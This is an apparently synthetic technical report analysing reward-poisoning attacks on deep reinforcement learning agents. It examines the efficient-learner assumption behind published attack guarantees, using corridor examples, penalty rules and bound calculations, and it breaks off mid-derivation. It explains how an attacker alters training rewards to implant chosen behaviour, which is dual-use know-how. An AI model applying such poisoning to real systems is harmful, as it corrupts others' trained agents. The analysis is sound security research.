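# Reward-poisoning guarantees in deep reinforcement learning when the learner is less efficient than assumed

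## Reward poisoning and why its proofs need an assumption about the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. The agent is never shown the right action, so it has only the rewards to learn from. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes these rewards during training so that the agent learns behaviour the attacker wants.

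Reward poisoning is a practical threat because rewards often come from people. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that rewards in recommendation systems are typically clicks, purchases or viewing time, and that a chatbot's reward may be the mood of the user's reply. A hostile user can poison these rewards just by reacting falsely. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to raise a product's ranking on a platform. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give another practical example, a simulator from an untrusted supplier. A poisoned agent keeps the bad policy it has learned after the attacker stops, whereas attacks that fool a trained agent by altering its observations work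 only while they continue.

### A corridor with an exit

Zhang and colleagues explain their attacks using a corridor of five cells, which is small enough to work through by hand. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into the wall. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the exit gives 1. The calculations here also assume that the agent starts in the leftmost cell, the exit is the rightmost cell, the move into the exit gives 1 with no deduction, and every attempt ends after at most 20 moves.

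The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an environment. An MDP has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (left and right), transition probabilities that determine the next state, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the exit or cut-off.

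A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its expected return is the sum of rewards in an episode, averaged over any randomness. Some papers discount later rewards, but the idea is the same. The agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, called the optimal policy (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In the corridor, the optimal policy is "always go right", which takes three moves with a reward of −0.1 each and a fourth with a reward of 1, for a return of 0.7. A policy of pushing left against the wall for the whole episode has a return of −2.

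The agent does not know any of this at the outset. If it only repeats whatever has looked best so far, it might never find the exit, so it has to explore, which means taking actions that look inferior in order to learn about them. The simplest method is to act at random on a fixed share of steps, called the exploration rate. As long as that rate stays fixed, exploration keeps causing errors. With a rate of 10% and two actions to choose from, half of the random moves are right, so the agent still errs on about 5% of its steps after it has learned everything there is to learn.

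In this setting the agent trains online, gathering its own data by acting. Offline training uses a fixed dataset instead, such as records of how doctors treated patients, where live experiments would be dangerous. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) explains that false rewards in online training also change what data the agent collects, so it may never observe how a good policy would have performed. An offline dataset still contains the good actions even if the attacker changes their rewards. The guarantees discussed below concern online training.

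### Deep agents and their test tasks

In the corridor, an agent can keep a table with one entry for each cell and action. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so no table can list them all, and deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked several widely used kinds of deep reinforcement learning agents.

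DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the return that follows each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores. The 2022 experiments use two refinements of it. Dueling DQN estimates the worth of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and double dueling DQN adds a correction for DQN's tendency to overestimate. These methods need a short list of actions. The other four algorithms in the experiments ran on tasks with continuous actions, such as the force at a joint:

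- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output an action and a second to score it, and explores by adding noise to the action.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) is DDPG with two scoring networks, of which it uses the lower score, and with less frequent changes to the policy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy that is partly random and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.
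- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how far each update can move it.

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents SAC as a modern off-policy method, which can reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy, and PPO as an on-policy method, which learns from what the current policy does.

The tasks are also standard. Most researchers now get them from Gymnasium, a software library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe as the maintained successor of OpenAI Gym (*Gymnasium*, 2024).

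| Task | What the agent has to do | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Push left or right |
| MountainCar | Rock a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill | Push left, right or not at all |
| LunarLander | Set a spacecraft down gently on a pad | Fire one of three engines or none |
| Hopper | Make a one-legged body hop forward without falling | Continuous joint forces |
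| HalfCheetah | Make a flat two-legged body run forward | Continuous joint forces |
| Swimmer | Make a jointed body swim forward | Continuous joint forces |

The tasks differ considerably in difficulty. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses a version with a maximum return of 200. Towers and colleagues consider the small physics tasks quick, simple checks for new algorithms, except for MountainCar, which is often hard to solve without a deliberate exploration mechanism. The last three tasks run in the MuJoCo physics simulator and have more dimensions and less regular dynamics.

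### What the attacker sees, changes and pays

The attacker sits between the environment and the agent. At each training step, it sees the state, the action and the true reward, and may change the reward the agent receives but nothing else. In the corridor, it can falsify the reward but cannot move the exit or push the agent.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, while a black-box attacker knows neither. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacker also knows the agent's current table of estimates, so only the outcomes of future random draws are hidden from it. Early attacks were mostly white-box, and *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) objects that such knowledge is hard to get in large environments and modern deep systems. Papers also apply the black-box label differently.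 Rakhsha and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, count the method of *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism* as black-box, while Xu and colleagues object that it needs the rule by which the agent updates its policy. Xu and colleagues' own attacker knows only which states and actions exist, and has too little memory or computing power to learn from what it has seen. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker also starts from nothing, but it faces a sequence of learners and uses the first ones to gather data about the environment.

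Two budgets, B and C, measure how much the attacker interferes, on the reasoning that large or frequent changes are easier to notice. B is the largest change to the reward at any single step. C measures interference over the whole of training, but papers define it in two ways. In the untargeted work of Xu and colleagues, C is the number of corrupted steps. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) and in the work of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, it is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker who subtracts 3 from the reward at 40 steps has B = 3 under either definition, but C = 40 under the first and C = 120 under the second.

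An untargeted attacker wants the agent to perform badly in the true environment and does not care how. A targeted attacker wants the agent's actions to match a particular policy, called the target policy π†. In Zhang and colleagues' example, π† makes the agent walk into the wall when it is in the leftmost cell.

### Training in a poisoned environment

A white-box attacker can in principle calculate how each false reward will change the agent's estimates, but a black-box attacker can't see the network and update rule needed for that calculation. After a penalty at step 500, for example, the agent may drop the action for good, try it again a thousand steps later, or hardly react, and the attacker can't work out which. Xu and Singh conclude that finding even a near-optimal attack is almost impossible under these conditions, since the attacker has no way to relate an algorithm's decisions at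 one step to its decisions at another.

In the black-box papers, the attacker fixes one rule before training begins instead of steering the agent step by step. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, it receives R̂(s, a) in place of R(s, a). Because the rule never changes, the agent's experience is exactly what it would be in an ordinary environment with the same states, actions and dynamics and with R̂ as its reward function. This is the poisoned environment, which the papers call the "adversarial MDP". So any statement that is true of an algorithm in every fixed environment is also true of that algorithm under attack.

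It is enough to assume that the algorithm learns to behave nearly optimally. The attacker then only has to choose an R̂ under which the nearly optimal policies are the ones the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker subtracts 3 whenever the agent steps right out of the leftmost cell. Walking to the exit now returns 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, while pushing against the wall for 20 moves still returns −2, so the best policy in the poisoned corridor is to stay at the wall. An algorithm that reliably finds best policies will learn to stay there, and the attacker doesn't need to know whether it is DQN, PPO or something unpublished.

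The arrangement also requires few changes to the rewards. Once the agent has settled at the wall, it triggers the penalty only when exploration makes it step right, about one step in twenty at an exploration rate of 10%. This depends on leaving the rewards of the desired actions unchanged. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, observe that an attacker who alters those as well may have to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts.

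An untargeted attacker can do damage without knowing where the exit is. Suppose the attacker draws one action at random for each of the four cells before the exit and subtracts 3 from the reward whenever the agent takes it. The agent can always avoid the penalties, but it can reach the exit without one only if the draw was "left" in all four cells, which has a 1 in 16 chance. In the other 15 cases, its best policy is to wander until time runs out. Xu and colleagues make the same point with a maze in which some crossroads have a single correct turning. They add that the attack is much weaker on an open floor, where a short detour avoids any forbidden direction, so there they penalise every action except a randomly drawn one. In both versions, an attacker who does not know the environment cannot calculate how large the penalty must be (more than 2.7 in this corridor) and has to guess high.

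Before anyone applied the idea to deep learning, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues had used it in finite environments, with an attacker who knew the environment but not the algorithm. Part of their paper concerns an agent that receives a complete description of the poisoned environment and computes the optimal policy from it, so the prediction holds by definition. For an agent that has to learn, they rely on algorithms with a proven limit on how much they lose while learning. Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 attack likewise requires a no-regret learner, meaning an algorithm whose average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero as training lengthens, and they remark that the learner's efficiency will "backfire". The 2026 analysis by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues uses the same logic.

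All of this depends on the rule staying fixed. Zhang and colleagues also study adaptive attacks, in which the false reward depends on the agent's current estimates. These can work much faster, but the agent is no longer in a fixed environment, so the usual proof that its learning method converges does not apply. Even a fixed rule can lapse if the attacker's budget is limited. Xu and colleagues impose hard limits on the budget in their experiments, and an attacker who reaches the limit has to let true rewards through.

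The statement about learners is the weaker part of the proof. It is a theorem for the finite algorithms, but Xu and colleagues have to assume it for DQN, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO in the environments where people use them. Their efficient-learner assumption is roughly that, in a fixed environment, the agent very probably ends with a near-optimal policy and mostly takes near-optimal actions while learning. In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) claim under a similar assumption that their attack works against any efficient learning algorithm.

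In the corridor example, the guarantee depends on both parts of the assumption. If the agent has not found the best policy by the end of training, it may end up with a policy the attacker didn't plan, perhaps a harmless one. If it still steps right on a third of its moves at the wall, the attacker has to change the reward on a third of those moves instead of a twentieth. Slow learning doesn't make an agent safe, though, because an agent that can't find the exit on its own would perform badly anyway. Xu and colleagues' attacks did poorly against dueling DQN on LunarLander, and they suggest that the assumption may not hold there. This raises the question of how much of the guarantee remains when the assumption is only roughly true.

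## The assumption in its formal versions

Papers on reward poisoning define an efficient learner differently. Work on finite environments assumes a no-regret learner, while the assumption about deep agents varies between papers. How much of an attack's guarantee still holds when the learner falls short of the assumption depends on which version the attack uses.

### No-regret learners

Regret is the sum, over all training episodes, of the optimal policy's expected return minus that of the policy the learner used. A no-regret learner's regret can keep growing, but must grow more slowly than T, the number of training steps. If regret grows with the square root of T, a learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps will have a regret of 1,000 after a million, and its average regret per step will have fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

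An attacker cares more about which actions the agent takes than about how much reward the agent loses, since it must intervene whenever the agent does something it wants to discourage. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) shows how to relate the two. Its attacker changes the agent's actions rather than its rewards, but the same reasoning applies to reward poisoning. The attacker intervenes only when the agent departs from the target policy, replacing the chosen action with the worst one available. Each departure then reduces the agent's expected total reward by at least a fixed amount, which Liu and Lai call the minimum gap. It is the smallest difference, over all states, between following the target policy and taking the worst action once before returning to it.

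The expected number of departures is therefore at most the regret divided by the minimum gap. With a regret of 2,000 and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 4,000 departures. With a gap of 0.01, it is 200,000, which does not constrain an agent that trains for only 80,000 steps. Liu and Lai also have to exclude target policies that take the worst action in some state, because the gap would then be zero.

Rakhsha and colleagues assume that, with high probability, the learner takes suboptimal actions fewer times than some limit that grows more slowly than T. An action counts as suboptimal only if no near-optimal policy would take it. They also assume that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy whose value is within some gap of the best. They note that sublinear regret is enough for both assumptions, and give UCRL2, UCBVI and UCB-H, three algorithms for finite environments, as examples.

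The limit on wrong actions restricts how much the attacker has to change rewards once it knows which ones to change. The clause about the final policy lets the attacker find out which ones those are. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, U2, begins by giving the early learners a reward of 0 or 1 at random for every action, so that all actions are equally good. A learner that rarely tried some action would not detect it if that action were slightly better than the rest. An algorithm with a guarantee for every environment must detect such a difference, so it has to try every action, and the attacker records what happens.

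In an environment with S states and A actions, this step requires the probability of not finding a good policy to be below 1/(8SA), which is 1.25% for five states and two actions. It also requires the value gap to be below about 35% of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. That share must be above zero, which excludes the five-cell corridor because a policy of always pushing left never reaches the second cell.

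*Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning* concerns order-optimal learners, a stricter class whose regret grows at the slowest possible rate, roughly the square root of T. An attacker who can change both rewards and actions can make any such learner follow any target policy without knowing the environment, using a total amount of manipulation that also grows roughly with the square root of T. If rewards are unbounded, changing them alone is enough.

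All of these results describe what happens as training gets longer, and they may not be informative at the lengths people actually use. Rakhsha and colleagues quote regret bounds of √(H⁴S²AT) for UCRL2 and √(H²SAT) for UCBVI, where H is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. With H = 20, S = 5, A = 2 and T = 80,000, and ignoring constant factors, the UCRL2 bound is 800,000, although an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 80,000 in that time. The UCBVI bound is about 18,000, or 22% of the maximum. Both algorithms may do far better in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee it. For a robot with continuous joint angles, S is infinite and neither formula gives a usable number.

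### A value gap and an action gap

Xu and colleagues state their assumption for deep agents, numbered 4.3, without reference to the number of states. Every efficient algorithm has three numbers, ε, δ and p, all much less than 1. After T steps in a stationary environment, meaning one whose dynamics and reward rule stay fixed, two things are true with probability at least 1 − p:

- Value clause: V(π₀) ≥ V(π*) − ε
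- Action clause: (1/T) Σ d(aₜ, π*(sₜ)) ≤ δ

V is the expected return, π₀ the learned policy and π* the optimal one. The action clause averages, over the steps of training, the distance d between the agent's action aₜ and the optimal action in the same state. With discrete actions, d is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't, so δ limits the share of wrong steps. With continuous actions, an exact match almost never happens, so d is the straight-line distance between the two actions divided by the largest distance possible. If a joint force can be anything from −1 to 1 and the optimal force is 1, applying 0.6 gives d = 0.4/2 = 0.2.

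Xu and colleagues define π₀ as the best policy the agent learns during training, so an agent that finds a good policy and then loses it still satisfies the value clause. "Best" has to mean best under the false rewards for the proof to work, but their experiments report the policy that did best under the true rewards. An agent that performs well early on and later learns what the attacker wants would look undamaged in those results.

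The failure probability also means something different in Assumption 4.3, where p is a fixed property of the algorithm that the attacker can't reduce. If one training run in ten goes wrong, p is at least 0.1. Liu and Lai, by contrast, can make their failure probability as small as they like. This loosens their bound only slightly, because the failure probability enters it only through the square root of a logarithm.

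Xu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable. A learning algorithm aims to find a near-optimal policy with high probability, so ε should be small for a small p. To do this efficiently, the algorithm has to explore inferior actions less often, so δ should be small too. They note that efficient algorithms for finite environments usually have such guarantees, and claim that the two common ways of exploring in deep reinforcement learning, random actions and added noise, satisfy the assumption. To check this, they ran their attacks on MountainCar with several algorithms and found that the agents rarely took the penalised actions after a few initial epochs.

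What an algorithm is designed to achieve is weak evidence for the assumption, because the algorithm may fall short. The guarantees for finite algorithms do not extend to deep agents. The MountainCar check is better evidence, but it tests only the action clause, and on only one task.

### Which environments the assumption covers

No algorithm can satisfy Assumption 4.3 as written, because the same ε, δ and p have to work in every stationary environment with a fixed T. One such environment is a lock with 20 switches, which the agent sets one per step. The state records the settings so far, and the only reward is 1 for the right combination. In 80,000 steps, the agent can try 4,000 of the more than one million combinations. If the right combination is chosen at random, any algorithm has about a 0.4% chance of finding it. So for every algorithm, at least one such lock almost never opens, and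 the algorithm's value gap on that lock is as large as possible.

Xu and colleagues presumably don't intend this. Their proofs use the assumption only in the poisoned environment, so a more charitable reading is that the agent learns efficiently there. Evidence for the assumption would then have to come from that environment too. But they chose T large enough for the algorithms to converge without an attack, which is evidence about learning from the true rewards, not the poisoned ones.

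Xu and colleagues also recognise that the attack itself can break the assumption. In continuous tasks, one of their attacks penalises every action farther than a radius r from a randomly drawn action. If r is tiny, the agent is very unlikely to find an unpenalised action. They tested only moderate values of r because the assumption may fail at the extremes. This is hard to reconcile with an assumption that is meant to hold in any stationary environment.

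Xu and Singh assume less about the learner for their targeted attack. They describe an efficient algorithm as one that mostly takes optimal actions or actions close to them. This includes the action clause without the value clause. The 2023 version of their paper also restricts the assumption to "feasible" environments, where the average action distance is at most δ with probability at least 1 − p. It assumes nothing about other environments, so the lock is no longer a counterexample.

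The difficulty is now whether the poisoned environment is feasible. The 2023 paper doesn't prove that it is, but assumes it separately in Assumption 4.8 and gives reasons for doing so. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, every wrong action brings a lower immediate reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of an episode to learn that the action was wrong. With continuous actions, the penalty shrinks steadily as the action approaches the target, so the agent can tell which way to adjust. In training logs, agents also move towards the target actions over time.

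These are good reasons to expect the poisoned environment to be much easier than the lock, but they don't provide a value for δ or p. The argument about immediate rewards also requires a penalty larger than any immediate gain from a wrong action.

The 2025 version refers to "any efficient learning algorithm." Under the 2023 definitions, this means any algorithm that learns efficiently in the poisoned environment. Efficiency in this sense depends on both the algorithm and the environment, and the same algorithm can meet the condition for one target policy but not for another. A black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the environment, so it can't check the condition in advance.

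### The scale of ε

It makes sense to require δ and p to be much less than 1, since neither can exceed 1. The value gap ε, however, is in units of return, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies ε by 1,000 without changing the task. The return ranges that Xu and colleagues list for their tasks show how much this scaling matters.

| Task | Range of returns | A value gap of 1, as a share of the range | 5% of the range |
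|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| Swimmer | 120 | 0.8% | 6 |
| CartPole | 500 | 0.2% | 25 |
| LunarLander | 1,200 | 0.08% | 60 |
| Hopper | 4,000 | 0.03% | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,000 | 0.01% | 600 |

An ε below 1 would be hard to achieve in MountainCar and practically impossible in HalfCheetah. ε is more sensibly interpreted as a small fraction of the range, but some of Xu and colleagues' own agents seem to miss even that standard without an attack. In HalfCheetah, the best DDPG and TD3 policies had returns of 9,341 and 9,610, short of the listed maximum of 12,000 by 20% to 22% of the range. In Hopper, SAC and TD3 reached about 3,500 out of 4,000, a shortfall of about 12%. These figures are rough because some of the maxima are estimates. A larger penalty can make up for some of the shortfall, but it requires a larger per-step budget B.

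### Ties between optimal actions

The action clause measures the distance to "the" optimal action, but there may be more than one. Take an open five-by-five grid with the start in the bottom left corner and the exit in the top right. Every route that goes only up and right takes eight moves, so all these routes are equally good. If π* goes all the way right and then up, an agent that goes all the way up and then right differs from it on four of the eight moves. The agent has an action gap of 0.5 and a value gap of zero.

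Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an action as wrong only if no near-optimal policy takes it. Their false rewards also make the target policy better than every other policy by a fixed margin, which rules out ties. Penalising all actions except one has a similar effect when there are few actions and the penalty is large enough.

Penalising a single action in each state is different, because several of the remaining actions may be equally good. An agent that switches among them can have a large action gap without triggering a penalty. In that case, δ overstates how much poisoning the attack requires.

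### The floor set by exploration

A fixed exploration rate keeps causing errors, which set a minimum for the action gap. At a rate of 10%, this minimum was 5% in the corridor, which has two actions. MountainCar has three actions, so a random choice is wrong two times out of three and the minimum is 6.7%, or about 5,300 steps out of 80,000. LunarLander has four actions, so the minimum is 7.5%.

Many agents explore more early in training. If the exploration rate falls steadily from 100% to 10% over the first tenth of training and then stays at 10%, it averages 14.5%, and the floor with three actions rises to 9.7%. In continuous tasks, exploration noise also sets a floor. For a joint force between −1 and 1, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the action by 0.08 on average, which gives an action gap of about 0.04.

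A gap of this size is compatible with Assumption 4.3, which in this respect requires less than the finite theory. The finite theory assumes a no-regret learner, which has to lose less and less per step, so an agent that keeps making costly random moves at a fixed rate doesn't qualify. Assumption 4.3 requires the share of wrong steps to be small but not to shrink, so the number of wrong steps can double when training is twice as long.

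Xu and colleagues' argument from exploration methods is incomplete because random exploration sets only a floor on δ. Suppose an agent explores on 10% of its steps, and on the other 90% the action it considers best is wrong 30% of the time. With three actions, δ is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.34. Exploration contributes only 0.07 of that, and the rest comes from the agent not having learned the task.

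### A good policy without good actions, and the reverse

An agent can also do well on the value clause and badly on the action clause. For example, an agent with three actions might act at random for the first 50,000 of its 80,000 steps, then learn the task and make no more mistakes. Its value gap would be zero and its action gap would be 0.42.

An attacker that penalises every action but one has to corrupt the reward on two thirds of the steps in the random phase. Xu and colleagues limited corrupted steps in their main experiments to between 0.5% and 20% of training. Even at 20%, the attacker would reach the limit after about 24,000 steps, long before this agent started to learn, and the agent would then learn from the true rewards.

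An agent can also take the right action on nearly every step and still have a bad policy. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and on the first step the agent chooses between two corridors, one with a reward of 100 at the end and the other with a reward of 10. After that, the right action is always to keep walking. An agent that always chooses the wrong corridor makes one mistake per 100 steps, so its action gap is only 0.01, but it gets a reward of 10 instead of 100.

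This matters for the targeted attack, because Xu and Singh rely on the action clause alone. Suppose the attacker wants the agent in the corridor with the smaller reward and changes the rewards so that entering it is optimal. An agent that still takes the other corridor and walks to the end matches the target policy on 99% of its steps. The average action distance is then 0.01, even though the agent never enters the corridor the attacker wanted.

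## How the attack bounds depend on the assumption

The attacks on deep agents by Xu and colleagues and by Xu and Singh each follow a fixed penalty rule, so the agent trains in a poisoned environment. Their proofs assume an efficient learner and require a penalty large enough to make the attacker's preferred behaviour optimal. If the learner is less efficient than assumed, some of the bounds loosen gradually, while others stop applying.

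### Three penalty rules

Each rule uses the distance d, introduced in the action clause, to compare the agent's action a with the action π†(s) that some policy π† would take in the same state. This distance ranges from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Change to the reward | Choice of π† | What an efficient agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action evasion (untargeted) | −Δ if d(a, π†(s)) < r, otherwise none | Random | The best policy that avoids the actions of π† |
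| Action inducing (untargeted) | −Δ if d(a, π†(s)) ≥ r, otherwise none | Random | The best policy that stays close to π† |
| Adaptive target (targeted) | −Δ × d(a, π†(s)) | The policy the attacker wants | π† itself |

Δ is positive in all three. The printed definition of action inducing has Δ < 0, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. This must be an error, because the theorem requires a penalty.

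With discrete actions, the distance is either 0 or 1 and the radius r makes no difference. Action evasion penalises one action in each state, as in the corridor example where the attacker drew a forbidden action for each cell. Action inducing penalises every action except one. The adaptive target attack does the same, but the attacker chooses π†. In CartPole, which has two actions, forbidding one is the same as inducing the other, so the two untargeted attacks are equivalent.

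The two attacks' rules differ more when actions are continuous. Suppose the force on a joint can range from −1 to 1, π† applies 0.2 and the agent applies 0.8, so d = 0.3. With Δ = 50, the adaptive target attack subtracts 15. The action inducing attack subtracts the full 50 if r is 0.25 and nothing if r is 0.35.

All three rules leave the rewards of the desired actions unchanged. Xu and Singh compare their attack with a "greedy" one that also adds Δ whenever the agent takes the target action. The greedy attack changes the reward at every step, for a total change of ΔT.

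Xu and Singh also prove that, among all rules that change the reward by at most Δ × d, theirs gives π† the largest lead over each rival policy in the poisoned environment. Their theorem states this only for the smallest of these leads, which is not very informative because a policy almost identical to π† trails it by almost nothing, but their proof covers each rival separately.

### The bounds for an efficient learner

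The targeted bound, Theorem 4.6, is the simpler one. It assumes that the agent learns efficiently in the poisoned environment and that π† is optimal there. With probability at least 1 − p, the agent's actions are then within δ of the target actions on average. In the remaining runs the average distance could be anything up to 1. The expected distance is therefore at most (1 − p)δ + p, which Xu and Singh round up to δ + p. Each step's change is at most Δ times the distance, so the total change follows directly:

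- Average distance to the target actions: at most δ + p
- Total change to the rewards: C ≤ (δ + p)TΔ

Xu and Singh trained agents on HalfCheetah for 600,000 steps and set Δ = 50 in some experiments. If δ and p are both 0.05, the total change to the rewards is at most 0.1 × 600,000 × 50, or 3 million. This is a tenth of the total change if the attacker applied the full penalty at every step. The bound still allows an average change of 5 per step, while a very good policy receives a reward of about 12 per step in this task.

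For the untargeted attacks, let V̂ be the true return of the best policy that never takes a penalised action, and V* the return of the best policy overall. If Δ is large enough, every policy within ε of the best one in the poisoned environment avoids penalised actions entirely. Its true return is then at most V̂. The agent learns such a policy with probability at least 1 − p, and in the other runs it might do as well as V*. Theorems 5.5 and 5.7 therefore give the same bounds for action evasion and action inducing:

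- Expected true return: V ≤ (1 − p)V̂ + pV*
- Corrupted steps, for discrete actions: C ≤ (1 − p)δT + pT

The bound on corrupted steps allows for a penalty at every wrong step in a successful run and at every step in a failed one. The next table shows how the bounds change with p when V̂ = 100, V* = 3,500, δ = 0.05 and T = 600,000, with Δ = 50 for the targeted attack.

| Failure probability p | Untargeted: true return at most | Untargeted: corrupted steps at most | Targeted: average distance at most | Targeted: total change at most |
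|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 134 | 35,700 | 0.06 | 1.8 million |
| 0.05 | 270 | 58,500 | 0.10 | 3 million |
| 0.10 | 440 | 87,000 | 0.15 | 4.5 million |
| 0.30 | 1,120 | 201,000 | 0.35 | 10.5 million |

All four bounds weaken in proportion to p. If the agent fails in 30% of runs instead of 1%, the untargeted attacker can still guarantee that the agent averages no more than 1,120, about a third of what it could have achieved. Individual runs can end far from this average. In the worst case the theorem allows, 70% of runs end at 100 and 30% at 3,500.

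The guarantee stops being useful well before p reaches 1, because a learner that often fails also does badly without an attack. Xu and colleagues call an attack trivial if the expected return under attack is at least (1 − p)(V* − ε) + pV_min, the return that the assumption guarantees without an attack. Here V_min is the lowest return of any policy. With ε = 400 and V_min = 0, this baseline is 3,069 for p = 0.01 and 2,170 for p = 0.3. The attack bound and the baseline are both about 1,670 at p ≈ 0.46. For larger p, the theorem doesn't imply that the attack did any harm.

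The action gap δ affects only the attacker's costs in the untargeted case, but it also limits the attack's success in the targeted case. The value gap ε appears in the condition that Δ is large enough, but in none of the four bounds.

### How large the penalty must be

For the untargeted attacks, the condition is that every policy that takes any penalised action has a return more than ε below V̂ in the poisoned environment. A policy with true return V that takes N penalised actions per episode on average has a poisoned return of V − ΔN, so the condition is V − ΔN < V̂ − ε for every policy with N > 0.

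Xu and colleagues used Δ = 25 for Hopper. With that value and the same V̂, V* and ε as before, a policy with a true return of 3,500 has to take more than 152 penalised actions per episode to fall far enough behind. That many is plausible for action inducing, since a good hopping policy would rarely agree with a random one over as many as 1,000 steps. But if good hopping needed only 100 penalised actions, the policy would still have a poisoned return of 1,000, well above V̂, and the agent would do best to accept the penalties.

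MountainCar is a closer case. Every step has a reward of −1, the best policies take about 100 steps, and an episode ends after 200. Xu and colleagues set Δ to 2.5. If a random π† agrees with a good policy on a third of its steps, action evasion lowers that policy's return by about 83, to −183, which is still better than the −200 for never reaching the top. Action inducing penalises the other two thirds of the steps and lowers the return by about 167, to −267. On this rough calculation, the condition fails for action evasion, but action inducing makes the good policy's return worse than never reaching the top. This is consistent with the greater success of action inducing against dueling DQN on this task.

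The targeted attack has a similar threshold, because Theorem 4.6 requires π† to be optimal in the poisoned environment. In the corridor, let π† be "stay at the wall in the leftmost cell, otherwise go right". With Δ = 2.6, walking to the exit returns −1.9 and staying returns −2, so an efficient agent walks out and departs from π† on one step in four. With Δ = 2.8, walking out returns −2.1 and the agent stays. Raising the penalty by less than a tenth therefore changes the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for finite environments, where an attack is infeasible if the limit on the per-step change is below one threshold and feasible if it is above another.

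With continuous actions, π† must also be optimal against small departures. If Δ is 50, an action 0.01 away from the target incurs a penalty of only 0.5, so it must not improve the return by more than 0.5. An environment where a slight change of force has a large effect could violate this condition even if large departures are penalized heavily.

Xu and Singh don't require π† to lead by any particular margin, although the agent may need a long time to detect a small one. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) includes the margin explicitly in its bound on how often the agent departs from π†, while Xu and Singh account for it only implicitly, through δ.

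### Policies that rarely break the rule

The untargeted condition has a more serious problem, because it also covers policies that almost never take a penalised action. Suppose an agent follows the best unpenalised policy, except that once in 1,000 episodes it reaches certain joint angles and takes one penalised action. With Δ = 25, the penalty averages 0.025 per episode, so the policy is still within 400 of the best. Δ would have to be about 400,000 to put it 400 behind, or about 400 million if the agent deviated only once in a million episodes.

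When states are continuous, there are usually policies that deviate arbitrarily rarely. No finite penalty then satisfies the condition for any ε above zero, and the theorems give no guarantee. The same happens in the small corridor if policies can act at random. When Δ = 3, an agent that walks out in one episode in 1,000 loses only 0.0003 per episode on average. The condition can hold there only if policies are deterministic, because then there are finitely many and the next-best one earns 0.3 less per episode.

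This failure is partly an artefact of the proof. A policy that deviates once in 1,000 episodes usually has almost the same true return as the unpenalised policy, so the attacker loses very little. It still counts as a complete failure under the theorem, which requires policies with no penalised actions.

The problem comes from penalising only some actions, and an attack that changes every reward can avoid it. Xu and colleagues consider one that reverses the sign of each reward, so that a policy's poisoned return is minus its true return. Any policy within ε of the best in the poisoned environment must have a true return of at most V_min + ε. With V_min = 0 and ε = 400, the limit is 400, and it doesn't depend on the size of a penalty. However, this attack has to change every non-zero reward throughout training, which is far too many changes for an attacker who wants to corrupt only a few steps.

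### A softer bound

A weaker result for the sparse attacks still holds when the learner is only approximately efficient. The bound below is this report's own deduction, not a result from Xu and colleagues' paper. It limits how much a learned policy can gain from penalised actions, but the policy may still take some of them.

It uses the advantage, which is the change in return if the agent takes some action once and follows a reference policy afterwards. By the performance difference lemma, the difference in return between two policies equals the sum of these advantages along the path that one of them takes, with the other as the reference. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first statements of the lemma, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a version for any two policies in episodes of fixed length.

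Let the reference be the best unpenalised policy, and let A be the largest advantage of any penalised action, measured in true rewards. Let V be the learned policy's true return and N the average number of penalised actions it takes per episode. The argument has three steps.

1. An allowed action can't improve on the best unpenalised policy, and a penalised one improves on it by at most A. By the lemma, V − V̂ ≤ AN.
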